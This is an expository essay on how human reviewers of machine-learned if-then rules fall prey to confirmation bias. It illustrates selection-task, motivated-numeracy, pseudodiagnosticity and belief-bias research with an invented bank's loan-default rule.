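The order changes when the predicted outcome is common. Suppose another rule at the bank reads "if a long-standing customer, then repayment" and covers 500 loans, of which borrowers repaid 480. The rule mentions repayment, so a reviewer who follows the wording will pull repaid files. Each repaid file provides only about 0.007 bits of information, because most borrowers repay anyway. A defaulted file provides 0.15 bits, about 20 times as much. The usual choice therefore works worst for rules that predict the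 majority outcome.

Oaksford and Chater's account also applies to negated rules. In these experiments "not a 3" covers eight of the nine possible digits, so the predicted outcome is common and the 3 becomes the more informative card. But when Stahl and colleagues fitted a later version of the model to their data, it described the answers poorly. They call this weak evidence against the theory, since another version might do better. The version they tested assumes that people choose each card independently of the others, as Evans's original explanation does, and that assumption looks wrong. Ragni and colleagues simulated 228 experiments 10,000 times each under it and found that the real answers were reliably more predictable than the simulated ones, so people evidently choose cards in combination.

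The explanations lead to different predictions about learned rules. Suppose the software prints the loan rule with the ending "then not repaid". If reviewers look for whatever the rule mentions, or test the opposite rule, more of them will pull repaid files, including some exceptions to the rule. If they respond to how rare the outcome is, the wording should make no difference, because "not repaid" describes the same 200 loans as "default". The card experiments cannot show which prediction is right, because "not a 3" could mean many numbers, while "not repaid" can mean only one outcome.

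### Permission rules

People do much better when the rule says what someone may or must do. A well-known example is the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. The cards stand for four people, and the participant has to find those who might be breaking the rule. Most people choose the beer drinker and the person who is too young. Ragni and colleagues compared such rules with abstract ones and with everyday statements of fact, such as how someone travels to a destination. The table gives the percentages for the four standard answers, with the cards labelled as in the plain rule about A and 3.

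| Kind of rule | Experiments | A only | A and 3 | A, 3 and 4 | A and 4 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36 | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| Everyday fact | 44 | 23 | 37 | 11 | 29 |
| Permission or duty | 80 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 64 |

Psychologists disagree about the reason. Griggs and Cox suggested that familiar content helps because people can remember cases that broke the rule, such as an under-age drinker. That cannot be the whole explanation, since some unfamiliar permission rules also help. Cheng and Holyoak proposed that people have general patterns of reasoning about permissions and obligations. Cosmides proposed a narrower ability to reason about social exchange and to spot cheats who take a benefit without meeting its condition. Stenning and van Lambalgen explain the main effects of permission rules by how participants understand the key expressions in the task.

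The task also changes with the kind of rule. With a permission rule, the participant takes the rule as given and looks for people who break it. An under-age drinker, for example, breaks the law on drinking without making it false. If the rule is a statement of fact, the participant has to find out whether it is true.

A learned rule is a statement of fact, so the 29% is a better guide to its review than the 64%. A borrower who meets both conditions of the loan rule and repays has done nothing wrong. But if the bank turns the rule into a policy, "if a missed payment and a temporary contract, then refuse the loan", it becomes a rule about what staff must do. An auditor could probably pick out loans that staff had granted against the policy easily. She would learn whether staff obeyed the policy, but not whether the learned rule was accurate.

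### When the rule is unwelcome

Unlike these experiments, *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) varied what participants wanted to be true. The researchers expected people to look for exceptions to an unwelcome rule, and so to solve the task more often.

In their first study, 44 students at Cornell University answered 24 questions about the strength and volatility of their emotions. The answers put each student clearly in a high or a low group for "emotional lability". The experimenter then described a supposed study of monks and rabbis and a hypothesis from it. Some students heard the hypothesis that everyone with low lability had died early, and others heard the same about high lability. Every student saw the same four cards, labeled "low lability", "high lability", "early death" and "late death", and had to choose two to turn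 over.

The hypothesis was a threat only to students in the group it concerned. Of these, 11 out of 24 (46%) chose the correct pair of cards, compared with 2 out of 20 (10%) of the other students. Nearly everyone chose the card for the group in the hypothesis, so the difference came from whether they also chose the late-death card. Picking two cards at random would give the correct pair one time in six (17%), so the unthreatened students did no better than chance.

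The second study used stereotypes that the students supplied themselves, such as "all women are bad drivers". Eighty students took part and could turn over as many cards as they thought necessary.

| Stereotype under test | Students | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, about the student's own group | 31 | 52% |
| Negative, about another group | 25 | 16% |
| Positive, about the student's own group | 14 | 14% |
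| Positive, about another group | 10 | 20% |

The positive stereotypes served as a check on whether familiarity helped students test a stereotype. Students presumably know the flattering stereotypes about their own group as well as the insulting ones, but this did not help them test the flattering ones. A negative stereotype about another group did not help either.

Dawson and colleagues explain the results using a distinction from Gilovich. People who like a claim ask whether they can believe it, and some supporting evidence is usually enough, while people who dislike it ask whether they must believe it, and so look for flaws. Oaksford and Chater's calculation does not predict such a difference from strength of belief alone. A reviewer can expect only 0.06 bits of information from a covered file whether she is 95% sure that the loan rule is right or 95% sure that the conditions are irrelevant.

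Students who tested a welcome rule did about as badly as those who tested a neutral one. The studies therefore show extra scrutiny of unwelcome rules but no extra leniency towards welcome ones, although success was so rare in the other groups that they could hardly have done worse. Similarly, the credit officer's distrust of temporary workers may affect how she checks the loan rule less than it affects how hard she looks for exceptions to a rule about permanent workers.

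This is the closest the selection task comes to reviewing a learned rule. The participants chose which records to inspect, and the researchers compared the same kind of check on welcome and unwelcome rules. In the first study, the rule also came from someone else. But the rules allowed no exceptions, so a single counterexample was enough to disprove one, and the participants saw no confidence or support figures. They chose cards but did not accept or reject the rule. They also had a personal stake, whereas most reviewers have at most a professional one.

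The studies also varied what people wished were true, not what they already believed. A student who had never thought about emotions and lifespan had no opinion for the rule to contradict. Some earlier experiments came closer to testing the effect of prior belief. According to Dawson and colleagues, Pollard and Evans asked people to test rules that they knew or strongly suspected were false from an earlier learning task, and the gain was modest. Fiedler and Hertel combined an instruction to look for counterexamples with grounds for suspicion, such as a disreputable manufacturer behind a claim about a drug. About 35% of their participants chose the correct pair.

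The effect of wishes may also be less regular than the two Cornell studies suggest. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015) used a variant of the task with pundits' claims about the 2012 American presidential election. The results depended on a combination of the participant's ideology, the predicted winner and whether the test came before or after the vote.

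### Whether the wording amplifies prior belief

A format amplifies confirmation bias when reviewers' prior beliefs affect their judgements more under that format than under another with the same content. The selection task suggests that if-then rules may do this, but only by inference, because none of the experiments above compared rules with another way of presenting a model.

A rule mentions the cases it covers and the outcome it predicts, and people tend to check what a rule mentions. A reviewer who has no objection to the loan rule will look at covered loans that defaulted, find what she expects and stop. A reviewer who dislikes the rule will go on to check the covered loans that were repaid. Whether a reviewer looks for exceptions therefore depends on her prior belief about the rule. If the format showed the exceptions to everyone, disliking the rule would have less effect on what a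 reviewer finds.

A rule also does not show how much each condition contributes. Kliegr and colleagues suggest that readers treat the conditions of a rule as equally important. In the bank's records, only missed payments predict the outcome, but an officer who distrusts temporary workers could think the contract condition matters just as much. Feature weights, which are numbers showing how much each input influences the prediction, might correct her. A learner that fitted weights to the same 1,000 loans should give contract type a weight close to zero.

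However, this argument does not show that rules amplify confirmation bias. If the wording narrowed everyone's search equally, reviewers would check less well, but their prior beliefs would matter no more than before. For amplification, the difference between how well reviewers check welcome and unwelcome claims must be larger with rules than with feature weights. Dawson and colleagues found a difference of 36 percentage points in both of their studies, but there is no matching figure for feature weights. A list of weights does not show exceptions either. If a model gives temporary contracts a large weight, the officer sees a separate claim about temporary workers, which may be easier to match with her opinion than a rule that combines temporary contracts with missed payments.

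Explicit conditions also let a reviewer search for exceptions. She, or a program, can filter the records for loans with a missed payment, a temporary contract and full repayment to get the complete list of 20 exceptions. If she filters only for a missed payment, she can see whether the contract matters. With a weighted score, each loan receives a total, and nobody can call a loan an exception until the bank sets a cut-off. A program can then list the repaid loans above the cut-off, but these may have reached it through different combinations of inputs, so the list does not test any one claim about borrowers.

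This is also an inference, since participants in the selection task had four cards and no filter. A reviewer who works by hand may also misread the "and" that joins a rule's conditions, whereas a program would apply it correctly. Kliegr and colleagues cite experiments by Hertwig and colleagues in which about a quarter of participants took "and" to combine two groups rather than pick out their overlap. Someone who read the loan rule that way would pull the files of everyone with a missed payment or a temporary contract, and would count as exceptions many repaid loans that the rule never covered.

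Whether the filter reduces the effect of prior belief depends on who decides to use it. If the reviewer decides, the results of Dawson and colleagues suggest that she will use it more readily on a rule she dislikes, and the difference in how she treats welcome and unwelcome rules will remain or even grow. If the software lists the exceptions for every rule, she will at least have the same evidence whatever she thinks of temporary workers.

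## How reviewers read the numbers beside a rule

A reviewer who never opens a loan file still has the figures that the software prints next to the rule. For the loan rule, these are a confidence of 80% and a support of 80 loans. Both figures describe only the loans the rule covers, so she cannot use them to tell how other borrowers fared.

### What confidence and support leave out

The rule's contract condition adds nothing. The earlier breakdown by payment record showed that borrowers with a missed payment and a permanent contract defaulted at a rate of 80%, the same rate as the borrowers the rule covers. Reviewers can't see this from the two printed figures, 80% for covered borrowers and 13.3% for uncovered ones, and the sixfold difference makes the rule look strong.

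A rule can have fairly high confidence even when its condition makes the predicted outcome less likely. Suppose another rule at the bank reads "if self-employed, then repayment" and covers 200 loans, of which borrowers repaid 150. It has a confidence of 75% and a support of 150 loans, nearly twice that of the loan rule. But 650 of the other 800 borrowers, or 81%, repaid, so self-employed borrowers were slightly less likely to repay than everyone else.

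### Shortcuts in reading a table

Psychologists study this kind of judgment with two-by-two tables, in which the rows show whether a supposed cause was present and the columns show whether the outcome occurred. As before, let *a* be the covered cases with the predicted outcome and *b* the exceptions. Let *c* be the missed cases and *d* the uncovered cases without the outcome. A common measure of association is the difference between the two rates:

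*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *c*/(*c* + *d*).

For the loan rule this is 0.80 − 0.13 = 0.67, and for the self-employment rule it is 0.75 − 0.81 = −0.06. The calculation uses all four numbers, but Wasserman and colleagues in 1990, and Kao and Wasserman in 1993, found that people give most weight to cases in which both the cause and the outcome are present, and least to cases with neither. A reviewer with this habit would attend most to the 80 covered defaults and least to the 780 uncovered repayments, which make the default rate outside the rule so low.

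In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) describe two shortcuts that most people take with such tables. Some compare only the two numbers in the top row, which for the loan rule are 80 defaults and 20 repayments. Others compare only the two numbers in the left column, the 80 covered defaults and the 120 uncovered ones. The column shortcut makes covered loans look safer because it ignores that there are nine times as many uncovered loans. The row shortcut happens to give the right answer for the loan rule but fails for the self-employment rule, where 150 repayments against 50 defaults look like good evidence.

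A rule's confidence is the percentage of cases meeting its condition that have the predicted outcome. A display that prints only confidence and support therefore doesn't correct the row shortcut, in which reviewers judge a rule from those cases alone. A reviewer who wants to compare them with the cases that don't meet the condition has to find those figures herself.

### Forgetting the alternative

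Suppose a colleague tells the credit officer that, among borrowers who missed a payment and then defaulted, 40% had temporary contracts. This figure is no evidence either way about temporary workers, though it sounds like evidence against them, because 40% of the borrowers who missed a payment and then repaid (20 of 50) also had temporary contracts. In 1979 Doherty and three colleagues coined the term pseudodiagnosticity for the tendency to choose worthless evidence of this kind and then draw a conclusion from it.

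Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the task with 167 students. Each student imagined finding a pot on a dive and had to decide which of two islands it came from. The pot had a wide mouth and a curved handle. The student could ask two questions, each about how common one feature was on one island. These were the answers available for the first pot:

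| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handles | 52% | 58% |

A student who asked both questions about Coral Island learned that most of its pots had wide mouths and most had curved handles, and would probably name Coral, even though both features were more common on Shell. The only useful choice was to ask about the same feature on both islands, and fewer than 30% of students did so with the first pot.

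After each of four pots, the students learned which island was correct. Half of them also had to uncover a third figure, which always completed a comparison between the islands. By the fourth pot, 71% of this group chose a useful pair of figures, compared with 33% of the others. Feedback alone often reinforced the mistake. In the group without the third figure, 41 students got the third pot right with useless figures, and all 41 chose useless figures again for the fourth. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a rule for poor reasons could keep relying on those reasons if the rule then performs well.

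Bayes' rule shows what the missing figure contributes. The odds of default among covered borrowers are the odds among all borrowers, multiplied by the share of defaulters the rule covers over the share of repayers it covers:

80/20 = (200/800) × (40%/2.5%), or 4 = 0.25 × 16.

The conditions together raise the odds of default sixteenfold. Among borrowers who missed a payment, the same calculation for the contract condition gives 4 = 4 × (40%/40%), so learning the contract type does not change the odds. Doherty and colleagues suspected that people find it much easier to think about two pieces of evidence under one hypothesis than about one piece of evidence under two hypotheses. If so, the officer will find it easier to collect facts about temporary workers who defaulted than to ask whether the same facts hold for those who repaid.

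### Reading the rule backwards

Of the covered loans, 80% defaulted, but the rule covered only 40% of the defaults. Mistaking one of these figures for the other is known as confusion of the inverse. A reviewer who takes the 80% for the share of defaults that the rule catches will expect it to miss 40 of the 200 defaults, when in fact it misses 120. The two figures are linked:

share of defaults covered = confidence × share of loans covered / base rate,

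which here is 80% × 10%/20% = 40%. They are equal only when the rule covers as many loans as default.

In their review, Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment by Villejoubert and Mandel in which participants estimated how likely something was to belong to a class. About half gave mostly estimates that matched the inverse probability. Kliegr and colleagues infer that readers will tend to take "if" in a learned rule as "if and only if". This does little harm with their example "if trunk, then elephant", because only elephants have trunks and all of them do. With the loan rule, it would lead readers to overlook three-fifths of the defaults. The review's summary table lists training in probability theory as a remedy, but its text cites a study by Edgell and colleagues that found such training ineffective. Clearer wording, which the review also recommends, seems the better choice. "Of the borrowers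 this rule flags, 80% defaulted" is harder to misread as the share of defaulters that the rule flags than "confidence: 80%" is.

The credit officer's own experience may encourage the confusion. If she mostly handles loans that have gone wrong, she knows how many defaulters had temporary contracts, but not how many temporary workers defaulted. She may then think the rule's 80% matches what she has seen, although the two figures measure different things.

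### Support is a matter of sample size

Kliegr and colleagues predict that analysts will attend to confidence and neglect support, which they explain as base-rate neglect. In the classic study of that bias, Kahneman and Tversky described a person drawn from a group of engineers and lawyers and asked which he was. Participants relied on the description and paid little attention to how many of each the group contained. The review's explanation is mistaken here because it confuses support with the base rate, as mentioned earlier. The mix of engineers and lawyers corresponds to the mix of defaulters and repayers among all loans, not to the support of a rule.

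Confidence already takes the base rate into account, as the odds calculation above shows. Someone who reads that 80% of covered loans defaulted does not need to lower that figure to account for default being uncommon. She does need the base rate to see how much the conditions add, which she cannot learn from support.

Support does indicate how much data lies behind the confidence. If the loan rule had covered ten loans and eight had defaulted, its confidence would also be 80%, but a standard 95% interval for the true default rate would run from about 49% to 94%. With 80 defaults among 100 covered loans, the interval runs from about 71% to 87%. Neglecting support is therefore closer to another bias in the review, insensitivity to sample size. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a large or a small hospital would record more days on which over 60% of newborns were boys. Only 22% of participants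 correctly chose the small hospital, where the daily share of boys varies more by chance.

Kliegr and colleagues also cite work by Griffin and Tversky, who found that people were most overconfident when evidence looked strong but rested on little data. Narrow rules with high confidence fit this description, and learning algorithms tend to produce too many of them. A human reviewer may therefore miss the error that the algorithm is prone to make.

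Two of the review's remedies still apply after the correction. One is to print an interval around the confidence, and the other is to give support as a number of cases instead of a percentage of the data set, because people wrongly judge a sample by its share of the population. A support of 8% at the invented bank means 80 loans, while 0.8% at a bank with 100,000 loans would mean 800.

### What expectation adds

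Anyone who takes these shortcuts may misread a rule, whatever she thinks of temporary workers. The misreading is confirmation bias only if people with different expectations read the same data differently.

In the late 1960s Loren and Jean Chapman showed students drawings of people, each labelled with the symptoms of the patient who had supposedly made it. The Chapmans had paired the drawings and symptoms so that they were not associated, but the students still reported the associations that many clinicians believed in, such as unusual eyes in drawings by suspicious patients. This became known as illusory correlation. In a 1984 review, Alloy and Tabachnik argued that people's judgments of association depend on both their expectations and the data. Expectations have the most influence when the data are weak or ambiguous, and when expectations and data conflict, judgments tend to lean towards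 the expectations.

The Chapmans' students saw their cases one at a time and had to keep count in their heads. A reviewer with a printed table doesn't have to count from memory, so her expectations might matter less.

### Politically charged tables

Kahan and colleagues tested whether expectations still matter when people see all four numbers. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from a fictional study and asked what it showed. Some participants saw how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a skin cream. Others saw the same numbers presented as counts of cities where crime went up or down, with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. For each topic, the researchers made two versions of the table with the column headings swapped, so that the same numbers supported opposite conclusions.

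*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example in which two common shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. A reader who compares 223 only with 75 (the row shortcut) or only with 107 (the column shortcut) will conclude that gun control increases crime. But crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and in 84% of those without. A rule learner could turn the same data into "if a city has gun control, then crime rises", with a confidence of 75% and a support of 223 cities.

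In Kahan's experiment, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans did about equally well on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, people were right more often when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues estimated this gap at 45 percentage points (±14) for people who were good with numbers, with seven correct answers on a numeracy test, and 25 points (±10) for people who were not, with three correct.

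Kahan and colleagues attribute the larger gap to selective effort. On their account, people stop at a shortcut if it gives a welcome answer, but if the answer is unwelcome, those with the skill work through the table and discover that the shortcut was wrong. The estimates fit this account: conservative Republicans with high numeracy did 21 points better than those with low numeracy when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime, but only 3 points better when the correct answer was that it reduced crime. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for rule review, since a bank would presumably give that job to people who are good with numbers.

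Later experiments support the effect of politics but mostly not the extra effect of numeracy. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, fixed their analysis in advance and did not find a larger political gap among more numerate people. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, count their study among those in which people did better when the right answer suited their politics. Lind and colleagues asked Swedes about refugee intake and crime, and found that 69% were right when the answer fitted their views and 51% when it did not. Numeracy, if anything, protected against this bias. Strömbäck and colleagues, however, reported results supporting the original claim.

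*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* tested gun control and four other divisive topics on a large probability sample of Americans. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political identity (95% interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people read the table better whether or not the answer agreed with their identity or their prior beliefs. The 9.3-point gap is much smaller than Kahan's, perhaps partly because his figures are estimates for people with clear political leanings, not averages over everyone.

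Ballarini and Sloman reported that their study of a method for reducing bias did not replicate the numeracy effect. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a post on Kahan's own research site, challenged the study as a replication. The dispute matters little now, given the later results.

These experiments sorted people mainly by politics, so the gap could reflect either group loyalty or an earlier belief about whether gun bans work. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge that the task cannot separate the two, but point out that the answers were wrong either way, because people were asked what the table showed, not whether such bans work. A reviewer faces both kinds of question. She may use her experience to decide whether to trust the loan rule, but not to read off how often covered borrowers defaulted.

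### Counts or percentages

Kliegr and colleagues advise software designers to give counts, such as "80 out of 100", instead of the percentages most now use. They rely on research by Gigerenzer and others, who found that people calculate the probability of a cause more accurately from counts than from probabilities. Counts also reduced the conjunction fallacy, which is the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. These are improvements in arithmetic and logic, and Kliegr and colleagues cite no evidence that counts reduce the influence of what the reader already believes.

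Kahan's results with political tables suggest that numbers alone do not prevent confirmation bias. Participants saw only counts, and their politics still affected their answers. The groups differed in size, so participants had to work out two proportions to compare them.

Gustafsson and colleagues tried adding percentages to a table of counts. They recruited British residents who were not Muslim and showed many of them a fictional study of whether more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism. Everyone saw the table first with counts only and later with help. In the second of two experiments, which had 1,004 participants, the help was percentages printed beside the counts. The main analysis compared people who scored especially high or low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures attitudes to authority, tradition and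 conservative values. The last two columns show how many were right.

| Score on the scale | Correct answer | Counts only | Counts and percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Extremism increased (fits their views) | 64% | 64% |
| High | Extremism decreased | 31% | 62% |
| Low | Extremism decreased (fits their views) | 66% | 87% |
| Low | Extremism increased | 47% | 74% |

The belief gap fell from 33 points to 2 among high scorers and from 19 to 13 among low scorers, although the 19-point gap was not statistically significant. These figures come from only 171 people. No group saw the table twice without percentages, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

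Making the task easier does not always narrow the belief gap much. In the first experiment, participants received a written explanation of the calculation, which included the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63% across both topics, but the belief gap shrank only slightly. Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that many participants did not read the text carefully. Baker and colleagues had earlier made the difference between the groups more obvious while still showing only counts. More people found the right answer, but the gap barely narrowed. Percentages in the table may have worked better because readers had only two numbers to compare.

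This is a reason to print both counts and percentages, as Kliegr and colleagues recommend at one point in their review. Counts show the reviewer how much data she has, and percentages let her compare groups of different sizes. For the loan rule, the display could read "80 of 100 covered loans defaulted (80%), against 120 of 900 others (13%)".

That line would still not show that the contract condition makes no difference. For that, the reviewer also needs to know that 120 of the 150 borrowers with a missed payment and a permanent contract defaulted. The participants in these experiments received the right comparison group with the table. A reviewer who has to ask for it may never do so if she is already sure that temporary workers are the problem.

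## How prior belief changes the weight given to evidence

A reviewer who has read a rule's figures correctly still has to decide how much they should change her mind. Suppose the credit officer is sure that temporary workers are bad risks, and a new rule implies that they are not. She could revise her opinion or conclude that something is wrong with the data. Psychologists have studied this choice mostly by asking people to evaluate research reports and short arguments.

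### Two studies of the death penalty

The best-known experiment appeared in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 48 who held strong and consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One followed murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which design supported which conclusion, so neither conclusion had the better method overall.

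The students first saw only each study's result. They then read about the method, criticisms of it and replies to those criticisms, and rated the study on scales from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the average ratings beside those from their own repetition of the experiment, which they ran online with 118 people in 2014.

| Rating | Group | 1979: study finding deterrence | 1979: study finding none | 2014: study finding deterrence | 2014: study finding none |
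|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well conducted | Supporters | 1.5 | −1.6 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| How well conducted | Opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 2.3 |
| How convincing | Supporters | 1.4 | −1.8 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| How convincing | Opponents | −2.1 | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

Both groups preferred the study that agreed with them, in 1979 and again 35 years later. The opponents in 1979 had a low opinion of both studies, so their preference came from harsher criticism of the study that disagreed with them rather than praise for the one that agreed.

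Lord and colleagues also asked the students how their views had changed. After reading about both studies, supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. The details of the studies seem to have mattered more than the results. When supporters had seen only the finding of no deterrence, they reported moving 0.7 points against the death penalty, but after reading about the method and the criticisms, they reported a shift of 0.7 points in favour. If reviewers behave the same way, notes on how an algorithm learned a rule could help them dismiss an unwelcome rule as well as assess it.

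### Reported change and measured change

The students' own reports are weak evidence that their views moved apart. Someone who has just written an essay defending her opinion may feel more convinced without giving a different answer to the original question. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the reading found the two sides moving apart. In their own replication, self-reported change again showed a large split.

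Other studies had more mixed results. Across four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial bias in how people judged essays on two controversial issues, and polarization in reported attitude change on capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between people who moved from a moderate view to a more extreme one and people who started out neutral and formed an opinion. Only the first group counts as polarized. Some people did polarize, but this was infrequent. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* does report that attitudes were stronger when measured a second time, especially among people with the strongest views and the most political knowledge. Its participants read arguments for and against a policy and, in one part of the research, could choose whose arguments to read.

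The 1979 experiment also had no control group, because every student saw the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned people to see different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence. Each study against deterrence lowered belief in it by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale among people with extreme views on capital punishment, and by about 0.2 points among people with moderate views. Each study in favour raised belief by about 0.3 points among people with moderate views. The estimate for people with extreme views was also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. On the whole, people moved in the direction of the evidence, whichever side they started on.

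A person can rate a study as poor and still learn something from it, so the biased ratings are compatible with the sensible changes in belief. This is less reassuring for rule review than for politics, because the bank acts on the officer's rating of the rule. Reading a contrary rule may well make her a little less sure of her belief about temporary workers, but if she rates the rule as poor, the bank will not use it.

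### Longer reading and more objections

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, studied how people arrive at such ratings. Fifty-four students, whose opinions the researchers had recorded four to six weeks earlier, read short arguments on both sides of seven issues. One argument for abolishing the death penalty was that courts may sentence innocent people to death, and one for keeping it was that an executed person cannot commit another crime. The researchers told the students to rate how well each conclusion followed from its premise, not whether they agreed with it.

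On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own view about half as strong as arguments for it, and spent significantly longer reading them. The exceptions were the execution of murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, the two issues the students said they knew least about. Afterwards the students had three minutes per issue to list their thoughts about one of the conclusions. They wrote more when they disagreed with it, though the difference was statistically significant on only three issues. On five issues, those who disagreed listed more objections than those who agreed.

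Edwards and Smith conclude that people take a welcome argument more or less at face value but deliberately search their memory for reasons to reject an unwelcome one. Dawson and colleagues explained their selection-task results in much the same way. Greater knowledge on one side cannot explain Edwards and Smith's result. In a second experiment, they selected students who scored similarly on a test of facts about the death penalty, and those who disagreed with an argument still listed more thoughts about it than those who agreed (5.2 on average, against 3.5).

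Students with strong emotions about the issue raised more objections, but they tended to repeat one objection in different words. A long list of faults in a rule may likewise contain the same fault several times.

### Believable conclusions

Errors caused by belief are easier to identify in logic puzzles, which have a correct answer, than in research reports or everyday arguments, whose strength people can reasonably disagree about. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are.

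The premises "no addictive things are inexpensive" and "some cigarettes are inexpensive" imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. They do not imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although everyone knows this is true. The premises would also hold in a world where expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

The researchers told participants to assume the premises were true and to accept only conclusions that necessarily followed. The table shows the percentage of conclusions participants accepted.

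| Experiment | People | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Participants showed more of this bias when the argument was invalid. Validity affected their judgments more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the first experiment, they accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises.

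Evans and colleagues offer several explanations. People may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only if they disagree, much as Lord's students seemed to do with research reports. Or they may not realise that a conclusion can be consistent with the premises without following from them, and so feel free to go by belief. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call these accounts selective scrutiny and misinterpreted necessity in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. Pre-test readers also rated the believable sentences further from the middle of the scale than the unbelievable ones, which were only about a point below it. That difference alone could make belief a stronger reason to accept a conclusion than to reject one.

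The bias does not seem limited to a particular type of person. In the third experiment, each participant judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 people who accepted one of them, nine also accepted the other. Of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. So a bank probably could not solve the problem by looking for reviewers who always follow the logic.

### Accepted errors and rejected truths

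If the officer reviews rules as these participants judged arguments, she will quickly approve a rule about the failings of temporary workers and search hard for faults in a rule that favours them. She will then accept some unsound rules because they fit her beliefs and reject some sound ones because they don't.

The acceptance rates for syllogisms can illustrate why both mistakes need to be counted, though they don't predict how people review rules. Suppose the officer reviews 100 rules of each kind and accepts them at the rates from the second experiment.

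| | Sound rules rejected, of 100 | Unsound rules accepted, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule agrees with her belief | 14 | 66 |
| Rule contradicts her belief | 38 | 13 |

The reviewer makes 80 mistakes about the 200 rules she likes and 51 about the 200 she dislikes. Her suspicion of the rules she dislikes is therefore useful here, and she would do better to be somewhat more suspicious of the rules she likes. Which group she makes more mistakes about depends on how many rules are sound. If four in five are, she makes about 24 mistakes per 100 rules she likes and 33 per 100 she dislikes.

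A bank is more likely to notice that it accepted a bad rule than that it rejected a good one, because it uses the accepted rule and some of the resulting decisions go wrong. It makes no decisions with a rejected rule, so nobody finds out that the rule was good unless someone tests it on later loans.

### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard for weighing a belief against new evidence, reads in odds form

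odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false.

Suppose the officer is 90% sure, or holds odds of 9 to 1, that temporary workers are worse risks than comparable permanent workers. She then receives a rule from a branch whose loans she has never handled, and the rule implies that contract type makes no difference. If such a rule is three times as likely to turn up when her belief is false as when it is true, the likelihood ratio is 1/3, and her odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%.

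She would still think she was probably right, and the standard allows that. A reviewer who ignores the evidence stays at 90%. The difference is small after one rule but grows with each further one. Two more independent rules of the same strength should bring the odds down to 1 to 1 and then to 1 to 3, or 25%, while a reviewer who finds a reason to dismiss each rule as it arrives is still at 90%.

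People who start from different points but agree on the likelihood ratio should revise their beliefs in the same direction. A colleague who gives the belief only a 10% chance should drop to about 4% on seeing the same rule. If both then see an equally strong rule that points the other way, the two ratios cancel and each returns to her original belief, so mixed evidence of this kind should not increase their disagreement.

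Two people may disagree about what the same evidence indicates. *Polarization and disagreement* gives the example of a cramped handwriting sample found at a crime scene. Alice thinks suspect A is more likely to write that way, and Bob thinks suspect B is. The sample therefore makes Alice more confident that A is guilty and Bob less confident, and both may be following Bayes' rule.

### Doubting a study because of its result

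Scientists, too, judge research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agree with their prior beliefs. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found this among advanced graduate students in the sciences and among practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversial issue. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people what they expected a study to find. Those whose expectation proved correct then rated the study's methods more favourably.

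This preference can be reasonable. If a thermometer shows 60 degrees Celsius in a cool room, it is sensible to conclude that the thermometer is broken. Edwards and Smith defend the extra scrutiny they observed on similar grounds. Looking for a flaw takes effort, so it makes sense to look where one is likely, and an argument for an improbable conclusion is more likely to contain one. They point out that a psychologist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect will check the procedure, while one whose experiment works as predicted will move on.

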